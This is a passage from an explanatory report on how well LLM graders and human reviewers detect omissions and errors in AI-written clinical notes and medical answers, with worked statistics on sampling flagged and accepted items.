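| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
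| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight designs did well on added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94) and poorly on omissions (0.50 to 0.63). The last four rows are stronger evidence that graders have trouble detecting omissions, because those graders had instructions to look for them and still reached only 0.54 to 0.63. The first four rows are weak evidence, because those graders had no such instructions.

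None of the eight designs would be much use for finding omissions in individual notes. The two that flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions also flagged about a third of the clean ones.

The pattern also appears outside clinical notes. Chen and colleagues found that small models reviewing lists caught planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions, while a stronger model caught the wrong entries about 1.5 times as often as the omissions. The pattern may be specific to models, though, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted errors.

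### Why rewording, voting and prompt optimization did little

Changing a grader's instructions can make it flag more notes without making it better at choosing which ones to flag. When the researchers told the yes-or-no grader to check completeness as well as support, it flagged 40.3% of notes with omissions, up from 9.6%. The share of clean notes it flagged rose almost as much, from 8.9% to 31.8%. Using scores instead of yes-or-no answers lowered both rates. Asking the grader eight times raised paired discrimination on omissions by only 0.04 on average.

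The instructions for a grader that the researchers' company uses in its own product included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not improve its grading. Adding an instruction to report omissions helped a little. The share of flawed notes flagged rose from 13% to 26% and the false-alarm rate stayed at 12%, but paired discrimination was still only 0.56.

The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that improves instructions automatically. A model rewrites the instructions using examples of the grader's mistakes, and GEPA keeps a new version if it scores better. In the most careful of three attempts, GEPA used 45 consultations to write new versions and 20 others to choose between them. The researchers then tested the versions on 47 consultations that GEPA had not used. One version scored 5.2 points higher than the original instructions on the 20 consultations but 2.3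 points lower on the 47. Another scored 0.4 points higher on the 47, far less than the normal variation between runs.

These attempts are limited as evidence because the graders had to answer without reasoning, in at most 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). The best instructions from the first attempt told the grader to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but it had no room to do that. When the researchers allowed reasoning, the grader's score on omissions rose from 0.55 to 0.67 with the same instructions. A search that allowed reasoning from the start might have found even better instructions.

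Fox and colleagues explain the failures much as Fu and colleagues explain theirs: a missing fact gives the grader nothing specific to look up.

### Listing the facts first

The remedy is to give the grader something to look up. Fox and colleagues' method works like this:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. There were about 39 per consultation.
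2. A second check removes unsupported and duplicate facts and rates the importance of the rest.
3. For each fact, the grader decides whether it is fully present in the note, partly present or absent.
4. A further check looks again for the facts that seemed to be absent.
5. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

In the consultation example, the first step would produce "She is allergic to penicillin". The grader would then only have to decide whether the summary contains that fact.

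A simpler version with only the listing and a present-or-absent check scored 0.79 on omissions in the 47 consultations held out from GEPA. The best of the eight designs scored between 0.53 and 0.65 over three runs on the same notes.

Giving a grader a list of the facts isn't enough. When the researchers gave an ordinary grader the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63, about 30% of the way to 0.79. Separate verdicts on the facts account for most of the remaining difference.

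Averaging the verdicts afterwards loses much of the benefit. With about 38 facts, one omission changes the average by less than three percentage points. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cutoff on average coverage caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. The same arithmetic applies to any recall score, so a score that compares systems well can still fail to show that a particular summary is unsafe.

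### Separate checks or a single prompt

The GEPA-generated instructions put the same procedure into a single prompt. With reasoning turned on, the grader using this prompt gave most clean notes a perfect 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs. The table compares the two methods on the full test.

| | Separate check for each fact | Single prompt with reasoning |
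|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired discrimination: omissions | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired discrimination: added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

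Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes, and 300 of them have an omission. Separate checks would correctly flag about 74 notes and wrongly flag about 19. The single prompt would correctly flag about 111 and wrongly flag about 43. Both methods would miss well over half of the flawed notes. The single prompt finds more omissions, but a doctor would have to reread each flagged note against its transcript to find what was missing. With separate checks, the doctor could go straight to the missing fact.

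Separate coverage checks are also poor at finding errors, because false additions don't lower coverage. Fox and colleagues recommend running a check for unsupported statements alongside them, which in effect measures errors and omissions separately.

The advantage of GEPA's instructions over ordinary ones is less certain. With reasoning turned on, a plain request to score support and completeness reached the same paired discrimination, 0.67. GEPA's version tended to give clean notes a 10, which is useful, but the researchers didn't check whether the plain version would do the same. The evidence for listing facts first therefore comes mainly from the separate checks.

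### Facts that the note states elsewhere

Both methods miss an omission when the note still states the removed fact elsewhere. Separate checks flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four (7%), about the same as its false-alarm rate. In one note, the examination section no longer recorded an important finding, but the doctor's overall impression still referred to it.

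Whether these are omissions is debatable. They aren't by the definition used for reference items so far, because the note does state the fact. Fox and colleagues reply that the fact is no longer where a reader would look for it. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the collection, the surviving statement was under a different heading. Someone who reads only the examination section would miss it, though a reader of the whole note would usually find it, since in 37 of the 61 it was in the assessment and plan.

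Detection rates rise from 24.6% to about 31% for separate checks and from 36.9% to about 44% for the single prompt if these notes don't count as flawed. If they do, the grader needs a different question, and Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section for the facts that belong there instead of checking the note as a whole.

### How far the results apply

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which builds commercial evaluation tools, and they designed the method with separate checks. They have released the note pairs, instructions and verdicts, so others can repeat the analysis.

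The test may also favour the paper's method, because both start from facts listed from transcripts. A cruder grader with its own instructions and fact lists did about as well on omissions (0.80), so the result doesn't depend on the exact instructions. But that grader also starts from a list of facts, so the test may still favour the whole approach. One of the paper's authors, a physician, also reviewed ten notes on which the method and the best ordinary grader disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the method every time.

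The choice of model matters too. When the researchers repeated two of the eight designs with a Gemini model, the gap remained, with scores of about 0.95 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. However, the better design now flagged 19% to 21% of the notes with omissions and at most 4% of the clean ones, which the first model couldn't do with any of the eight designs. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, separate checks with Gemini caught 22.1% of the flawed notes and the ordinary grader caught 16.5%. Listing facts still helped, but much less than with the first model. The Gemini model always reasons before it answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the reasoning.

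Reasoning didn't remove the gap in the first model either. It improved scores on both omissions and added or altered content.

Planted omissions are also simpler than real ones, because each flawed note has exactly one. The researchers ran three of their graders on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. An earlier audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of these and found nothing wrong with the other 174.

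| Grader | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt, original cutoff | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single prompt, new cutoff | 32.2% | 5.2% |
| Best of the eight designs | 29.9% | 9.8% |

Some of the "other" notes probably have omissions that the audit missed, so the true false-alarm rates may be lower. Even so, the original cutoffs clearly don't carry over to real notes. With a new cutoff, the single prompt still does better than the ordinary grader, but by a much smaller margin than on the planted omissions. An evaluator using either method would need to set the cutoff on the kind of notes the grader will see.

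### A study that points the other way

Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the reverse in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*. Models grading replies from mental-health chatbots caught far more of the omissions than of the hallucinations. The correct labels came from people, including clinicians, patients and carers. Three people had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disagreements.

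| Grader | Fault | Faulty replies flagged | Flags that were right | Faultless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Hallucination | 15.4% | 14.6% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | Omission | 71.8% | 24.1% | 51% |
| o3 | Hallucination | 7.6% | 10.7% | 2% |
| o3 | Omission | 85.6% | 20.2% | 76% |

The last column, calculated from the other two and the graders' published accuracy, explains much of the apparent reversal. The graders caught most omissions because they reported omissions in most replies, including at least half of those that had none. On a smaller set in which half of the replies had an omission, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.67 for a grader that flags every reply.

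We can put the rates on roughly the same scale as Fox and colleagues' measure by calculating how often a grader would rank a faulty reply below a faultless one, counting ties as half. For omissions, the result is 0.60 for GPT-5 and 0.55 for o3, within the range of Fox and colleagues' eight designs. For hallucinations, it is 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.53 for o3, far below their range of 0.79 to 0.94. The two studies therefore mostly agree about omissions but disagree about added errors.

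Differences between the tasks could explain this. Hussain and colleagues' graders had no source to consult, so catching a hallucination required background knowledge, for example that no drug called "Anxiolyze-500" exists. An omission meant missing advice, not a missing fact from a transcript. In one example, a user mentions thoughts of self-harm, and the chatbot suggests talking to a friend but doesn't mention a crisis line or emergency services. A model can generate that advice from general knowledge, so it has something specific to look for. But it can also generate more advice for almost any reply, which would produce many false alarms.

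The lack of a source is probably only part of the explanation. Fox and colleagues tried their best ordinary grader on clinical texts without a source, some of which had one wrong detail. It caught 51% of the faulty texts at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Errors in counselling may be harder to recognise, and people found the labels difficult too. Even after Hussain and colleagues excluded the weakest annotators, the remaining 55 had an average F1 of only 0.54.

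Hussain and colleagues' own remedy also replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. A model rates features of the reply, such as how relevant it is and how much it hedges, and a conventional classifier combines the ratings. This method had an F1 of 0.64 on omissions, compared with 0.36 for GPT-5, but the comparison isn't fair because F1 is easier to raise when faults are common. Judging by the published figures, about half of the replies were faulty in the new method's test and only about 18% in GPT-5's. Flagging every reply in the new method's test would have scored about 0.67.

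## What human verification establishes

Evaluators often support an automatic score by reporting that people verified it, which can mean any of three checks. Reviewers may have checked whether each statement the grader rejected is really wrong, looked for errors among the statements it accepted, or checked whether the answer covers each item on the reference list.

Having a person check the errors that the grader flagged can remove false alarms from the error count, but it can't add errors that the grader missed. Adding those requires the person to search the answer for them. Neither check affects recall, which depends on the decisions about which parts of the reference the answer covers.

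### Why confirming flags is not enough

Suppose a grader checks 1,000 statements and flags 100 as errors. People review only those 100 and confirm 47, which becomes the reported count. If 5% of the other 900 are also wrong, they contain 45 uncounted errors, and the true total is 92.

The original count of 100 was closer to the true number of errors than the verified count of 47. The grader's false alarms had roughly offset the errors it missed, and the review removed only the false alarms.

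The remedy is to sample both groups:

estimated errors = F × p + A × m

F is the number of flagged statements, and p is the share of reviewed flags that are real errors. A is the number of accepted statements, and m is the share of reviewed accepted statements that are wrong. The estimated total number of errors is F × p + A × m, which in the example is 100 × 0.47 + 900 × 0.05, or 92.

Each sample has to be random, and the evaluator has to scale up the two results separately. If reviewers checked all 100 flagged statements and 100 of the accepted ones, they would find about 52 errors in 200 statements. Applying that 26% error rate to all 1,000 statements would give 260 errors, nearly three times the actual number.

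The sample of accepted statements must also be fairly large. If reviewers found 10 errors in 200 accepted statements, the 95% confidence interval for m would be about 2.7% to 9.0%, so the total could be from 72 to 128. Even a sample of 100 with no errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, or 27 errors among the 900 accepted statements.

### An audit of cardiology answers

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked both groups. They had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about four European guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared each claim with up to five retrieved guideline passages. The researchers ran the test three times with each of four retrieval methods. Across all runs, GPT-4.1-mini flagged 606 claims as contradicting a guideline,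 counting repeats.

| What the audit found | Flagged claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True error | 284 | 47% |
| Checker's mistake | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Follows another version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

The last two rows depend on what the evaluator counts as an error. Someone who needs answers to follow the current guideline could reasonably count the 37 claims based on another version as errors, which would raise the share of true errors to 53%.

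The 606 flags came from only 160 distinct claims, of which 59 (37%) were true errors. This is lower than the 47% share among flags because the checker flagged true errors more times, on average, than other claims. Claims flagged under all four retrieval methods were true errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for claims flagged under only one.

Masimov and colleagues don't say who first classified the claims. Baghirli, a practising internist, reviewed the 62 distinct claims classified as likely true errors. She confirmed 59 and moved three to "correct according to another source". Her review didn't include the other 98 claims, so, as in the example above, it could lower the number of true errors but not raise it.

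The first classification may have missed true errors. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 claims again using the same passages, and it rejected 113 of the 235 that the audit had attributed to mistakes by the checker. If all 113 were true errors, the share of true errors would be 66% instead of 47%. That is an extreme case, because two models can misread the same passage in the same way, but a clinician's review of those 113 claims would have been useful.

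To estimate how many errors the checker had missed, the researchers drew 300 accepted claims and had GPT-5.4 judge those again as well. It disputed 11. The internist checked all 11, along with 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, and two of the 89 others. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives the error rate among accepted claims:

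(11/300) × (3/11) + (289/300) × (2/89) = 3.2%

The unweighted figure, 5 errors in 100, would have been too high because the internist checked every disputed claim but fewer than a third of the others.

Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of the 14,274 claims the checker accepted, or about 452, were wrong. The flagged claims included 284 true errors, so on these figures the checker caught only 39% of all errors. The 95% confidence interval for missed errors is wide, from 95 to 963, so the share caught could be from 23% to 75%.

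Masimov and colleagues report, as one of their main results, that only 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error after the system rewrote flagged claims and checked the new answers. But they counted only errors that the checker was still flagging at the end. The 452 missed errors amount to about one for every four answers. Most accepted claims probably stayed in the final answers, so far more than 1.7% of those answers are likely to contain an error.

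Rerunning the checker is an easy way to find some of the errors that a single run misses. A single run caught between 36% and 41% of the 59 distinct errors, while three runs together caught between 71% and 80%. These percentages overstate the share of all errors caught, because the 59 don't include errors that every run missed.

Confirming flags still matters when a system acts on them. Of the 75 distinct claims the checker flagged by mistake, 15 were correct until the system rewrote them into errors.

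### What it takes to confirm an error

If a reviewer confirms almost every flag, the grader may be excellent, or the reviewer may simply be inclined to agree. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *One note in three*, their audit of 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes. A model proposed possible errors, and 5,898 of them went to two reviewers, the same model and one from another company, which were told to reject any they defensibly could. After a third model settled disagreements, 618 findings remained.

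A physician on the research team reviewed 21 of the surviving findings mixed with 9 rejected ones, without knowing which were which. The physician judged 20 of the 21 surviving findings to be genuine errors, but also all 9 rejected ones, which weakens the result as support for the audit. A clinician from outside the team reviewed a different sample and accepted all 12 surviving findings and all 4 rejected ones. Together, the two reviewers accepted 45 of 46 findings.

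Fox and colleagues acknowledge that these reviews can't show whether nearly all the findings were real or clinicians tend to accept whatever they are asked to check. The rejected findings didn't settle the question because nobody knew they were false. A better test would be to plant false flags, such as telling reviewers that a note omits a fact it plainly states, and see how many agree.

If the clinicians were right, the audit instead rejected genuine findings. The 13 rejected findings in the two reviews came from a group of 1,697 that the models had rated important but rejected. If even half of that group were genuine, they would outnumber the 618 that the audit kept. Thirteen findings are too few for a firm estimate, but they show that the count of 618 depends heavily on how strict the models were.

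Fox and colleagues measured the effect of strictness by giving one of the models 1,295 of the same findings with new instructions to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error was 28% under the original procedure and 97% under the lenient instructions.

Those reviewers were models, but the question may affect people's verdicts too. In another review, the same physician considered whether the models had been wrong to reject ten omissions, gave a verdict on eight, and thought none of those eight rejections was wrong. The two samples contained different kinds of findings, so the verdicts don't contradict each other, but "is this a genuine error?" and "should the audit have counted this?" are different questions.

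Clinicians may also disagree when they answer the same question. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in medical documents were real. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A report that people confirmed 47 of 100 flags is therefore hard to interpret without the reviewers' instructions, the number of reviewers for each flag and the rule for settling disagreements.

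### How much people find without flags

Searching an answer for errors is harder than judging whether a flagged error is real, because nothing shows the reviewer where to look. In a separate 2026 study, Bergman and colleagues, who worked for the company whose product they were testing, compared AI-written notes with clinicians' notes for 385 consultations in five countries. Fox and colleagues report that clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes (about 24), while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% (about 94).

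Either the clinicians missed many errors or the automated reviewer raised many false alarms. We can be sure the true rate lies between the two figures only if the clinicians raised no false alarms and the automated reviewer missed no errors. Clinicians could check the reviewer's flags to measure its false alarms, but they would also need to examine a sample of the notes that neither had flagged to look for errors both had missed.

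Human reviewers seem to miss many faults. Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians review AI-drafted messages to patients with planted errors and omissions. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of each kind. If the clinicians in Bergman and colleagues' study had caught 30% of the faulty notes, the true rate of faulty notes would have been about 21%, not far below the automated reviewer's figure. This comparison is only suggestive, because messages differ from consultation notes and a faulty note may contain several errors.

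*For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, warns that omissions may be especially hard for people to spot. Biro and colleagues' results don't show that difference, since the physicians missed most of the planted errors as well. The review also cites evidence that human editing can work well, reducing clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence read strangely, so these errors are probably easier to notice than a plausible but wrong dose.

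Low detection rates also make the sampling method undercount errors. In the example with 1,000 statements, suppose reviewers read all 900 accepted statements but notice only 30% of the errors. They would find about 14 of the 45, and the estimated total would be 61 instead of 92.

An evaluator can correct for missed errors by planting known errors among the statements. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 30%, and dividing the number of real errors they found by 0.3 gives an estimated total of about 45. The marked-fish method for estimating how many items a reference list lacks uses the same reasoning. The correction works only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones.

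People can also search a sample of whole documents. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe to create 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. The physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of the notes they evaluated. They were reviewing notes of their own consultations, so they could compare each note with what they remembered, but they couldn't notice the omission of a fact they had forgotten. The 18% applies to the other 7,189 notes only if the evaluated ones were typical.

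### When people and graders disagree

Evaluators can also compare a grader's labels with people's and have someone settle the disagreements. In 2024, Wei and colleagues did this for SAFE, their search-based checker. SAFE's labels matched those of crowd annotators on 72% of statements. The researchers reviewed a sample of the disagreements and judged SAFE's label correct in 76% of them.

If the researchers judged that sample correctly, it can show whether SAFE or the annotators were more accurate. When the two gave the same label, both were right or both were wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the disagreements. SAFE was right in 76% of the disagreements and the annotators in at most 24%. Disagreements made up 28% of all statements, so SAFE's overall accuracy was higher by at least about 15 percentage points.

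The sample of disagreements isn't enough to determine SAFE's overall accuracy. If every label that SAFE and the human annotators agreed on was right, its accuracy was 93%. If a tenth of those labels were wrong, it was 86%. Measuring its accuracy would require checking a sample of the agreements too.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for citations. Human assessors and GPT-4o judged whether the first passage cited for each sentence gave it full, partial or no support. For some topics the assessors worked from scratch, and for others they saw GPT-4o's label first. Another person rechecked 537 disagreements without relying on either label.

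| | From scratch | GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Sentences judged | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Assessor and GPT-4o gave the same label | 56% | 72% |
| Assessor chose "no support" | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-4o chose "no support" | 18% | 19% |
| Disagreements: recheck matched GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| Disagreements: recheck matched the assessor | 31% | 37% |

Agreement was 16 points higher when assessors could see GPT-4o's label. The two conditions used different topics, so seeing the label may not explain the whole increase. The agreement expected by chance was almost the same in both conditions (34% and 35%), so a difference in how often each label occurred doesn't explain the increase.

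Seeing GPT-4o's label could have helped the assessors or misled them. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. An assessor who saw a label of "full support" might look again and find that text, or might accept a wrong label. Either way, the 72% is not independent evidence that GPT-4o was right. A clearer test would give the same sentences to two groups, show the labels to only one, and compare both groups' judgments with carefully checked answers.

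Thakur and colleagues conclude that models can be a reliable alternative to human assessors for this task. The recheck suggests that GPT-4o was more accurate than these assessors, by about 9 points in the from-scratch condition. But it also implies that GPT-4o was wrong in about half of the disagreements, and so mislabelled more than a fifth of all sentences even if every label it shared with an assessor was right. These figures are rough because they depend on one person's judgements and on a sample with the same number of disagreements from each topic. GPT-4o and the assessors still ranked the competing systems in a similar order, as models and people did when grading completeness at TREC.

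Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o much more strongly than the human rechecker did, so using it to settle the disagreements would have favored GPT-4o more. Both models chose "partial support" for about half of the rechecked sentences, while the rechecker chose "full support" for half. Two models can agree because they share a tendency, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Checking items marked as covered

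Completeness scores also need human checks of both the items marked as covered and those marked as missing. Suppose a grader compares answers with a total of 1,000 reference items and marks 700 as covered and 300 as missing, for a recall of 70%. People review the 300 reported omissions and find that the answers cover 60 of them, which raises recall to 76%. If 10% of the 700 items marked as covered are actually missing, the answers cover 630 of those items plus the 60, so true recall is 69%, and reviewing only the omissions made the score less accurate.

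The formula for sampling both groups is:

estimated recall = (C × (1 − f) + M × g) / (C + M)

C is the number of items marked as covered, and f is the share of those that a review finds to be missing. M is the number marked as missing, and g is the share of those that the answer does cover. In the example, the corrected share of covered items is (700 × 0.9 + 300 × 0.2) / 1,000, or 0.69.

Reviewers who check only the omissions a grader reports can miss its false matches. In the consultation example, suppose the grader treats "5 mg" as a match for "10 mg" and reports only the penicillin allergy and the return visit as missing. A reviewer would correctly confirm both omissions, and recall would stay at 6/8, although the answer covers only five items. In practice, a grader can both miss omissions and report false ones. The FACTS grader passed 17% of the answers that people considered incomplete,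 and people disagreed with about a third of the coverage failures it reported.

Reviewers also need a rule for facts that appear in an unexpected place. In the scribe audit, a model classified 10 of 40 rejected omissions as rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Fox and colleagues point out that one widely used annotation scheme counts a fact as missing if it isn't in the required section. Reviewers following that scheme would probably have counted some of those 10 as omissions, so two careful teams with different rules could report different recall for the same notes.

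Even perfect coverage decisions can't reveal a fact missing from the reference list. Comparisons between systems may still be reliable despite such gaps. In Voorhees's pilot, the two assessors used separate lists and ranked the systems almost identically.
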